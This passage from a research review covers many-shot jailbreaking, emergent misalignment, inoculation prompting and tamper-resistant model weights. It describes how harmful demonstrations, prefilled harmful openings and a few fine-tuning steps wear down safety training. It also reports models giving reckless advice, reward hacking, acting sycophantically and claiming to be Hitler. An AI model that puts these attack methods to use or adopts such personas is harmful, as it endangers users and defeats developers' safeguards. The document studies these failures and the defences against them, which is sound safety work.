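Lowering $\gamma$ also only delays the change, unless $\gamma$ falls to zero. Lowering the exponent $s$ has a stronger effect. If $s$ fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the crossover would move from 16 to 256 examples for the first model and from 64 to 4,096 for the second.

### Testing the formula

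Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five personas that the model normally avoids: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. For each persona, 1,000 questions asked whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of them, so the model could not match it by always agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers.

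The probability of the persona's answer rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. Bigelow and colleagues also changed the starting point directly with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. To make the vector, they subtracted the model's average activations on one set of contrasting prompts from its average on the other. If $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ its effect per unit, the full formula is

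$$\text{log odds} = am + b + \gamma N^{s}$$

Steering towards the persona moved the whole curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering away from it moved the curve to the right. In the second imaginary model, steering that added 4 to the log odds would reduce the crossover from 64 examples to 16, and steering that subtracted 4 would raise it to 144. Near the crossover, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can switch the model from one behaviour to the other.

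The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $s$ to the model's average behaviour, leaving out some steering strengths each time, and then predicted its behaviour at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. These high correlations show that the effects of steering and examples add up as the formula predicts. They are weaker evidence that a tester could forecast the effect of 128 examples from the effect of ten, because the held-out data covered new steering strengths rather than longer prompts.

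The formula also worked when Llama had to learn switched sentiment labels for financial sentences. Steering was less reliable. It usually worked in only one or a few layers, had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini, and broke the pattern when it was very strong. All the models were small, and the theory covers only a choice between one behaviour and its absence. Answering "yes" to a statement about manipulating people is also very different from helping someone manipulate them.

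The number of examples needed to outweigh safety training varies greatly between behaviours, even in a single model. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a separate experiment on the same Llama model, using prompts that demonstrated an assistant insulting its user. Another language model judged 2% of the replies inappropriate with no examples, 42% with four and 96% with 48. The first four examples raised the log odds of an inappropriate reply by about 3.6, and the next 44 together raised them by about 3.5. But on one set of harmful questions, four examples had almost no effect, and even 48 produced inappropriate replies only 44% of the time.

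### Does safety training change only the starting point?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether safety training makes harmful behaviour harder to learn from examples or only less likely at the start. Their formula, for two possible behaviours, gives the odds of the demonstrated one after $n$ examples as

$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

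The $\rho$ terms are the probabilities of the two behaviours before any examples. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of such an example under each behaviour, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from it. Taking logarithms gives $b + \gamma n$, where $b = \ln(\rho^+/\rho^-)$ and $\gamma = K\ln(P^+/P^-)$. This is Bigelow and colleagues' formula with $s = 1$.

Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant and usually includes safety training. Instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful answers and of three undesirable personality traits. With enough examples, however, the probability of the demonstrated behaviour still approached its maximum. The researchers concluded that tuning had changed $b$ but left the model's knowledge of the behaviour intact,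 perhaps because developers use much less computing power for tuning than for the original training.

This conclusion depends on the formula, but other formulas fit the data about equally well. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with two power laws and a logistic curve on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors of all four were between 0.160 and 0.168, and the logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian law. They state that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian law was better at forecasting. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve from small artificial models and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the simple power law.

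The artificial models also show that training can change more than the starting point. Each model had learned to predict symbol sequences from five sources, and Arora and colleagues then trained it further on one of them. A modest amount of this training mainly changed the starting probabilities, moving them sharply towards the favoured source, and larger models needed more of it. With still more training, the models also became worse at predicting the other four sources. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, damaged the model's knowledge of every source, including the favoured one.

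### When the examples disagree

Real conversations mix many kinds of request. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open models with prompts containing up to 128 examples of an assistant helpfully answering both harmless and harmful requests. They then asked 1,404 harmful questions, each with two random selections of examples, and measured how often the models complied.

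If the examples taught a general rule of "comply with every request", harmless and harmful ones would count equally. Dai and Patel rejected this for all four models. To measure the separate effects, they fitted

$$\text{log odds} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\ln(N_h + 1) + \beta_2\ln(N_b + 1)$$

where $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples dilute the effect of the harmful ones. The last column of the table converts $\beta_2$ into the estimated effect of adding 32 harmless examples.

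| Model | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | about half |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | about 46% lower |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | no significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | about 12% higher |

The belief model would predict OLMo's result if helping with harmless requests were equally likely under both possibilities, because a harmless example would then be no evidence either way. For Llama and Gemma, Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the persona of a "helpful and harmless" assistant, although most of the examples had nothing to do with safety. That would make the examples evidence for refusing. The result may also arise because attention weights have to add up to 1, so extra harmless text may leave less weight for the harmful examples. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

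The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, three of the models complied most often when the harmful examples came last, nearest the question. Moving them to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle had nearly the same effect as putting them first, so compliance depended on whether there were harmful examples near the question. The belief model cannot explain this, because $N$ counts examples regardless of their position. Its $\gamma$ is an average over examples that may have very different effects.

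OLMo's developers had released copies of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could find out when harmless examples stopped increasing compliance with harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, harmless examples increased compliance ($\beta_2 = +0.092$). After DPO, in which a model learns from better and worse answers, the effect was no longer detectable. The final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but did not change this pattern. DPO therefore seems to have separated OLMo's general helpfulness from its willingness to help with harm. The other developers had not released such copies, so the finding rests on one model.

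GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely complied, whatever the number or order of the examples. Dai and Patel suspect that its safety training included prompts with many harmful examples. In the formula, its $b$ may be so low that 128 examples don't bring it near the crossover, or its $\gamma$ may be close to zero. Its compliance stayed too low throughout to tell which, and the difference would matter only with longer prompts.

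A model can refuse a request and still learn from the examples in the prompt. When every example answer began with the same neutral label, Llama copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals. When the label was a phrase expressing willingness to help, Gemma used it in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. Llama's behaviour suggests that a model could, in principle, learn format and other harmless patterns from examples without learning to comply.

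### Defences as tests of the theory

A defence that lowers only $b$ should shift the curve to the right without preventing its eventual rise, while one that brings $\gamma$ or $s$ close to zero should flatten it. Anthropic first tried fine-tuning a model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks. The model then needed more demonstrations before it reliably gave harmful answers, but it still gave them eventually. On the power-law graph, the line had moved up without changing slope.

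Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. These included ordinary conversations, some number-sequence puzzles, and many-shot attacks followed by proper refusals or polite replies. With 48 attack examples in the prompt, the share of appropriate replies rose from 4% to 100% for insults and from 56% to 98% for one set of harmful questions. It also rose to at least 96% on two sets of harmful questions from sources not used in training.

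The slope became much flatter, which Ackerman and Panickssery present as evidence against the earlier finding that fine-tuning changes only the starting point. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of attacks in their training data. A flatter slope alone doesn't show that examples count for less, because lowering $b$ can also flatten it. In the imaginary models above, going from one example to four reduces the loss on the harmful answer by 30% when $b = -4$ but by only 14% when $b = -8$, with $\gamma$ and $s$ unchanged. But lowering $b$ can't explain the results of three of the four tests, where the slope after fine-tuning was level or slightly reversed, so further examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. In the fourth, further examples still made it more likely, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that failures would begin at about 256 examples, more than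 they could fit in the prompt.

The two-weight model stops responding to labels if half of them are wrong in training, which suggests how fine-tuning could have this effect. Ackerman and Panickssery's training likewise put harmful examples before answers that did not follow them, so the outer loop could teach the model to ignore those examples. The training also included number puzzles whose right answers did follow from the examples, which could teach the model to keep learning from examples in general.

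The fine-tuned model kept that ability, at least on one task. It was as good as the original model at working out, from examples alone, how to turn a row of ones and zeros into a row of "odds" and "evens". It also refused fewer harmless requests than before. It did worse in long, friendly conversations, where the judging models preferred the original's replies by 52% to 23% on one set, though they rarely found anything wrong with the new ones. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its explanatory style. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one small model with prompts of at most about 8,000 tokens, so their result shows that training can flatten the curve over that range, but we don't know whether it stays flat in much longer prompts.

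They also tried steering the model by adding a vector to its activations, to help it tell its own words from text the user supplied. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Fine-tuning was evidently more selective than steering.

Another defence uses in-context learning, the same mechanism that many-shot attacks exploit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question. On a standard set of harmful requests, this lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2%. The rate stayed at about that level or below with up to 256 harmful examples. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives 63.5% both as the result for 32 examples and as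 a peak reached at 64.

The effect of the refusal depended heavily on its position. At the beginning of the prompt, it lowered the success rate only to 58.0%, and in the middle to 42.5%. This result fits Dai and Patel's finding about recency much better than a theory based only on the number of examples, which would predict that one refusal among dozens of harmful examples has almost no effect, wherever it appears.

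Chen and colleagues explain many-shot attacks as implicit fine-tuning, with each harmful example acting like a small gradient step and the refusal like a large step back. They found that as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the model's internal representation of a harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. This fits the gradient account, but Bigelow and colleagues' theory also predicts movement along a direction as evidence accumulates. The mathematical argument for implicit fine-tuning assumes that examples act as small gradient steps, which is disputed for pretrained language models.

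The results also do not show whether the refusal changes $b$ or $\gamma$. Without the defence, the success rate for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, rose from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. If the refusal subtracted a large enough constant from the log odds to bring 39.5% down to 3.5%, it would bring 22.0% down to about 1.5%. Chen and colleagues report rates of no more than 3.5% over the whole range, which fits a lower $b$ and a flatter curve equally well.

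The side effects were small. With the added refusal, Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 9.0% without it. With MUSE, a method that fine-tunes the model on curated safety data, the figure was 28.0%, and attacks still succeeded 25.0% of the time. Llama's average score on seven tests of general and long-context ability fell by 0.3 points with the added refusal and by 1.8 with MUSE. Chen and colleagues did not separately report how well the defended models learned new tasks from harmless examples, the ability most closely related to the one they were counteracting.

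Their results without defences also complicate the finding about model size. In the same test, many-shot attacks succeeded 10.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, far less often than against the two small open models. The commercial models differ from the small ones in safety training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, but it does show that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to overcome in practice.

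Developers can also act before the prompt reaches the model, which leaves $b$, $\gamma$ and $s$ unchanged. A shorter context window would limit $N$, but it would also limit harmless examples. Anthropic had better results with software that classified prompts and modified them where necessary, which in one case cut the attacks' success rate from 61% to 2%. The drawback depends on how often such software interferes with legitimate prompts, and Anthropic was still studying that trade-off in 2024. Interference would most harm users who supply many examples. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, found that going from a few examples to hundreds or thousands brought significant gains on a wide variety of tasks.

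## Can a few narrow examples change conduct on unrelated questions?

In most of the many-shot experiments, the last question was a request for the same kind of harm as in the examples. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a model given examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly when a user asks something harmless about another subject. For example, a model given examples of reckless investment tips might advise a lonely user to cut off their friends. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not directly address this problem, because the user's request is harmless.

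A few narrow examples can change a model's conduct on unrelated questions, whether the model is fine-tuned on them or sees them in its prompt. Researchers first found this effect by fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but it takes only a handful in a prompt.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

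The original experiment had two controls. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more informative because it kept the assistant's answers from the harmful dataset and changed only the apparent reason for them.

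The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Examples other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice in several fields misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, and that subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than cartoonish ones. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced some misalignment even with harmless examples, in which an assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

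Schreiber and Goldstein tested how reliably the effect appears. They had models complete 240 neutral sentence openings and compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote that the speaker would go after the person with a gun.

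Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all 12. Some of that result may be ordinary learning, since many of the test sentences also concern safety and harm.

### Eight examples in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues found in 2025 that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rates were 2% to 17% for bad medical and security advice and zero for insecure code. But the prompts in such experiments presented the bad advice as questions and answers and left a space for the next answer, so they both exposed the model to harmful text and cued it to continue.

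Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the effect of seeing harmful advice from the effect of being invited to continue giving it. They presented eight pieces of risky financial advice, or eight pieces of dangerous advice about extreme sports, in two formats with the same wording. The demonstration prompts showed each user's question with the assistant's harmful answer, then ended with a new question for the assistant to answer. The document prompts presented the harmful answers as excerpts to consult and left out the earlier users' questions.

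The new questions came from a standard set of 64, mostly on subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, with some about money and safety. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of eight examples in each field, which gave 640 answers per condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total as "not misaligned", since removing them could have inflated the misalignment rate.

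Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave these results:

| Source of the eight examples | Demonstrations | Documents | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports advice | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points (22.0 to 41.6) |

The difference between the two formats had the same direction in all ten sets of examples. If format had no effect, either direction would be equally likely in each set, and all ten differences would have the same direction with probability $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002.

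The effect extended to questions far from the examples. On the 35 questions with no connection to money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people, demonstrations produced rates of 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents. When a user described feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given demonstrations recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the model given documents suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

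Errors by the AI judge, Claude, could have created this gap, so two people independently labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and a third person settled the few disagreements. They found misalignment in 31.3% of the answers given after financial demonstrations and 26.3% of those given after sports demonstrations, but in at most 1.3% of the answers given after either set of documents. Claude had flagged about 85% of the answers that the people called misaligned and about 1% of the rest. In a second audit, of 80 answers from the later experiments, a human rater confirmed all 14 cases that Claude had flagged and found 20 more, so the reported rates for those experiments are probably too low.

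### The invitation to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways. To find out which mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice to Gemini in other formats, with 128 answers for each.

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers with an open reply | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
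| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68.0% |
| Log of the assistant's own answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label made clear that the answers were not examples to follow. Attributing the advice to the assistant was not enough either. In further tests with real multi-turn conversations, histories of harmful answers produced a misalignment rate of at most 4.8% unless the prompt also asked the model to continue the pattern. When Liu and colleagues kept the request but replaced the bad advice with good advice of the same length, the rate was zero. The effect required both bad behaviour and some invitation to continue it, which could be as slight as an open reply.

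Models also differed in whose behaviour they continued. With an explicit request, Gemini followed harmful financial advice from a software tool (44.8%) nearly as often as advice from its own earlier turns (52.4%). Grok 4.1, from xAI, followed advice from its own turns 35.2% of the time but from the tool only 1.0% of the time.

Without an explicit request, Grok's gap between demonstrations and documents was much smaller than Gemini's, at 10.9 points for financial advice. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of about 6 points after examples of false beliefs and almost none after financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each. If the answers are independent, a model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 32. These three models are probably less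 susceptible than Gemini, but the test could have missed an effect almost as large as Grok's. Older open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

Gemini also departed from the pattern in many-shot jailbreaking, where more examples have a stronger effect. It gave misaligned answers 40.6% of the time with only two financial examples, and about as often with four or eight. The rate then fell to 9.4% with 32 examples and 7.8% with 64 as refusals became more common. This test used a single pool of examples, so the later examples themselves could have caused the fall, but it still shows that many bad examples can be less effective than a few.

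A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, largely prevented the effect in Gemini. When Liu and colleagues used user messages that explicitly told the model to continue the harmful pattern, it gave misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When they added a system prompt that marked the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of four tests were misaligned. They did not test attacks designed to overcome such an instruction.

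### Examples as evidence about the speaker

One explanation extends the Bayesian account by proposing that the model infers the kind of speaker as well as the kind of text. Examples of bad advice make it more likely that the speaker is a character other than the helpful assistant, and that character's habits affect answers on every subject.

A small calculation shows why narrow evidence could have broad effects. Suppose a model starts out 98% sure that the speaker is a careful assistant. It gives 1.5% to a person who is reckless about everything and 0.5% to one who is reckless only about money. Each bad financial tip is five times as likely to come from either reckless speaker as from the careful one. Eight tips multiply the odds against the careful speaker by $5^8$, or about 390,000, which practically rules it out. But they do nothing to separate the other two:

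$$\frac{p(\text{reckless in general}\mid Z)}{p(\text{reckless about money}\mid Z)} = \underbrace{\frac{p(Z\mid \text{reckless in general})}{p(Z\mid \text{reckless about money})}}_{1}\times\underbrace{\frac{0.015}{0.005}}_{3}$$

$Z$ again stands for the examples. The model now gives a 75% probability to the generally reckless speaker, although every example was about money. On this account, bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions when it comes more often from general bad character than from a narrow fault.

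The persona explanation accounts well for the second control in the insecure-code experiment, because a teacher's request gives an honest assistant a reason to write insecure code. It also explains why quoted documents had so little effect, since they are poor evidence about the assistant's character. The explanation also fits the slightly larger effect of subtle mistakes, if a concealed error suggests worse intentions than an absurd one.

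Some of the prompt results fit this explanation less well. A log of the assistant's own harmful answers should be strong evidence about its character, yet the log alone had little effect on Gemini. Sixty-four examples should also be more convincing than two. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of their result, since a model that obeys a request to continue would be harmful after harmful text and harmless after safe text. They tried to control the effect by changing the activations of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, but failed, so they do not claim to have found the internal cause.

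### Closeness to the training data

The main rival explanation for the fine-tuned models is that bad behaviour spreads to questions the original model represents similarly to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activations on each prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful its answers were.

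The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

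The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues compared the same material written as advice and as code, the code version produced on average 52.5% less misalignment. They also found no single internal direction for misalignment. In a model misaligned by medical advice, removing the direction associated with that training lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

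Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply give the model an evil persona. For comparison, they put eight evil answers in the prompts of four unmodified models. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged +0.43, whereas it was negative after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that prompts and fine-tuning spread bad behaviour differently, although the eight answers covered a wider range of subjects than Liu and colleagues' narrow set. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because a model could learn a bad character that it adopts more readily in contexts resembling its training.

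Dubiński and colleagues found this behaviour when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of questions unrelated to programming. But when a system prompt asked it to answer the same questions as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and with only 20% insecure code it was still 22.3%. In terms of the calculation above, the helpful conversations had ruled out a speaker who is always bad, but not one who is bad whenever the prompt looks like code, which Dubiński and colleagues call a "conditional persona".

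Schreiber and Goldstein offer a third explanation, that training for too long wears away a model's earlier alignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned over 90% of the coding task by the eighth of 40 training steps, before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they could stop training before it did and still keep at least 90% of task performance. When they trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared too early to avoid at that level of performance. Their account is useful for deciding when to stop training on code, but it does not explain why the extra training affects unrelated answers, and it cannot apply to prompts, which involve no training.

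### Inoculation prompting

If bad behaviour spreads because of what it implies about the assistant, then giving the assistant a different reason for the behaviour should limit the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. The answers in the training data stay the same.

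In their first test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The added sentence already explained the Spanish, so the model did not learn it as a general habit.

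They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, unpopular tastes, and reward hacking (passing a test without doing the task properly). The sentence greatly reduced misalignment on unrelated questions in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to 3%.

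The sentence's meaning mattered. A prompt describing a coding assistant that often makes subtle errors also worked, but a similar description that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right sentence makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less to change. For a choice between two behaviours, a gradient step changes the log odds of the trained behaviour in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. If the added sentence raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.9, $1-p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.1, so the change is about a tenth as large.

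Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found support for this explanation in a separate study with the same main title. They tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training, so the researchers could not use this measure to choose between them. One of the best inoculation prompts for reward hacking was a single worked example of it, which suggests that the kind of input that can spread a bad habit from a prompt can also help limit it in training.

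The method is sensitive to wording. On the sycophancy task, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation can also interfere with useful learning. The Spanish sentence, for example, made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to use capitals.

### When the bad behaviour returns

More seriously, inoculation can make bad behaviour depend on a cue instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

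Another experiment used a dataset that, after training, makes GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question contains a particular formatting instruction. Inoculation, which here meant adding the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But using the same sentence at test time raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the claim back at a substantial rate. A second inoculation sentence worked much better, and the behaviour returned only with prompts very similar to it.

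The original control with teachers' requests had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that data was almost never misaligned on standard questions, but its misalignment rate averaged 7.1% when the questions had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, repeating the inoculation sentence at test time made about 22% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the figure was about 12%, and similar or opposite sentences produced no misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning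 for its production models. A model also learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, so the results for answers written by another model may overstate the problem there.

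## Can a few training steps undo safety training, and can models be trained to resist them?

Besides causing emergent misalignment, fine-tuning can directly weaken a model's refusals. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount is enough, sometimes even with harmless data. The problem is hardest for open-weight models, because once the weights are published for anyone to download, developers can't supervise further training or withdraw the copies. Several groups have therefore tried to make the weights resist harmful fine-tuning before release, by running MAML's outer loop with its aim reversed. So far, this has mostly delayed harmful fine-tuning rather than prevented it.

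### Why so few steps are enough

Pretraining makes ordinary language models easy to fine-tune, much as MAML does, although nobody trained them for that purpose. Predicting varied text requires features that are useful for many tasks, and fine-tuning only has to recombine them. Having such features would correspond to a large $u$ in the two-weight model. Safety training comes later and may barely change them. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath.

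Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the wrapper mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" to the version of the model without safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the equivalent version of Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its measured effect by making the opening likely. Each safety-trained model's predictions also differed greatly from those of its original version for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much less after that.

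This kind of safety fails once a harmful answer has got past its opening. When safety-trained models were given harmful answers that were already under way, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. Safety training rarely covers this situation. People who write example answers don't naturally start a harmful one and then refuse, and a model that always starts with a refusal during reinforcement learning almost never reaches the point where it could be penalised for continuing.

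Harmful fine-tuning also acts mostly on the opening of an answer. As with inoculation prompting, a gradient step has the most effect where the trained behaviour was unlikely. A safety-trained model gives a harmful opening a probability close to zero, but once a harmful answer has begun, its later words are already fairly likely, so they contribute less to the gradient. The gradient is therefore strongest where safety training changed the model most. Qi and colleagues found much larger gradients for the first few tokens than for later ones in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

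Developers can make refusals deeper by training a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues found that this made a model more robust against several kinds of jailbreak. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO did, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. But a model that is harder to divert in the middle of an answer is not necessarily harder to retrain, since fine-tuning can act on every token. Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that limits how much the first few tokens of an answer can change, and it reduced the damage to safety training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could require this method, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not.

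### MAML with its aim reversed

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed weights that are useful for a desired task but give no advantage to anyone who fine-tunes them for a harmful one. Chelsea Finn, one of MAML's inventors, was a co-author. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attack during training. The inner loop takes $K$ gradient steps on the harmful task, which produce the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. The outer loop then solves

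$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_k)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the loss on the desired task and $\mathcal{L}_h$ the loss on the harmful one. MAML minimises $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$, which also measures the loss after adaptation, but with a plus sign. MLAC averages over all $K$ steps, so the defence has to hold throughout the simulated attack. The term $\mathcal{L}_d(\theta)$ has no counterpart in MAML. Without it, the outer loop could succeed by wrecking the whole network.

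A network can have a high loss and still retain the harmful ability. For example, if a mail program marks every urgent email "can wait" and every other email "urgent", its loss is very high, but anyone can recover the right answers by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore corrects the simulated attacker's outputs for such reversals before measuring the loss.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on a very small language model, BERT-tiny, using professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to infer their gender. After MLAC training with 16 inner steps, fine-tuning the model for up to 1,000 steps did about as badly on the blocked task as starting from random weights. Simulating the attack in the inner loop was essential, because a simpler defence without it had no apparent effect on performance after fine-tuning.

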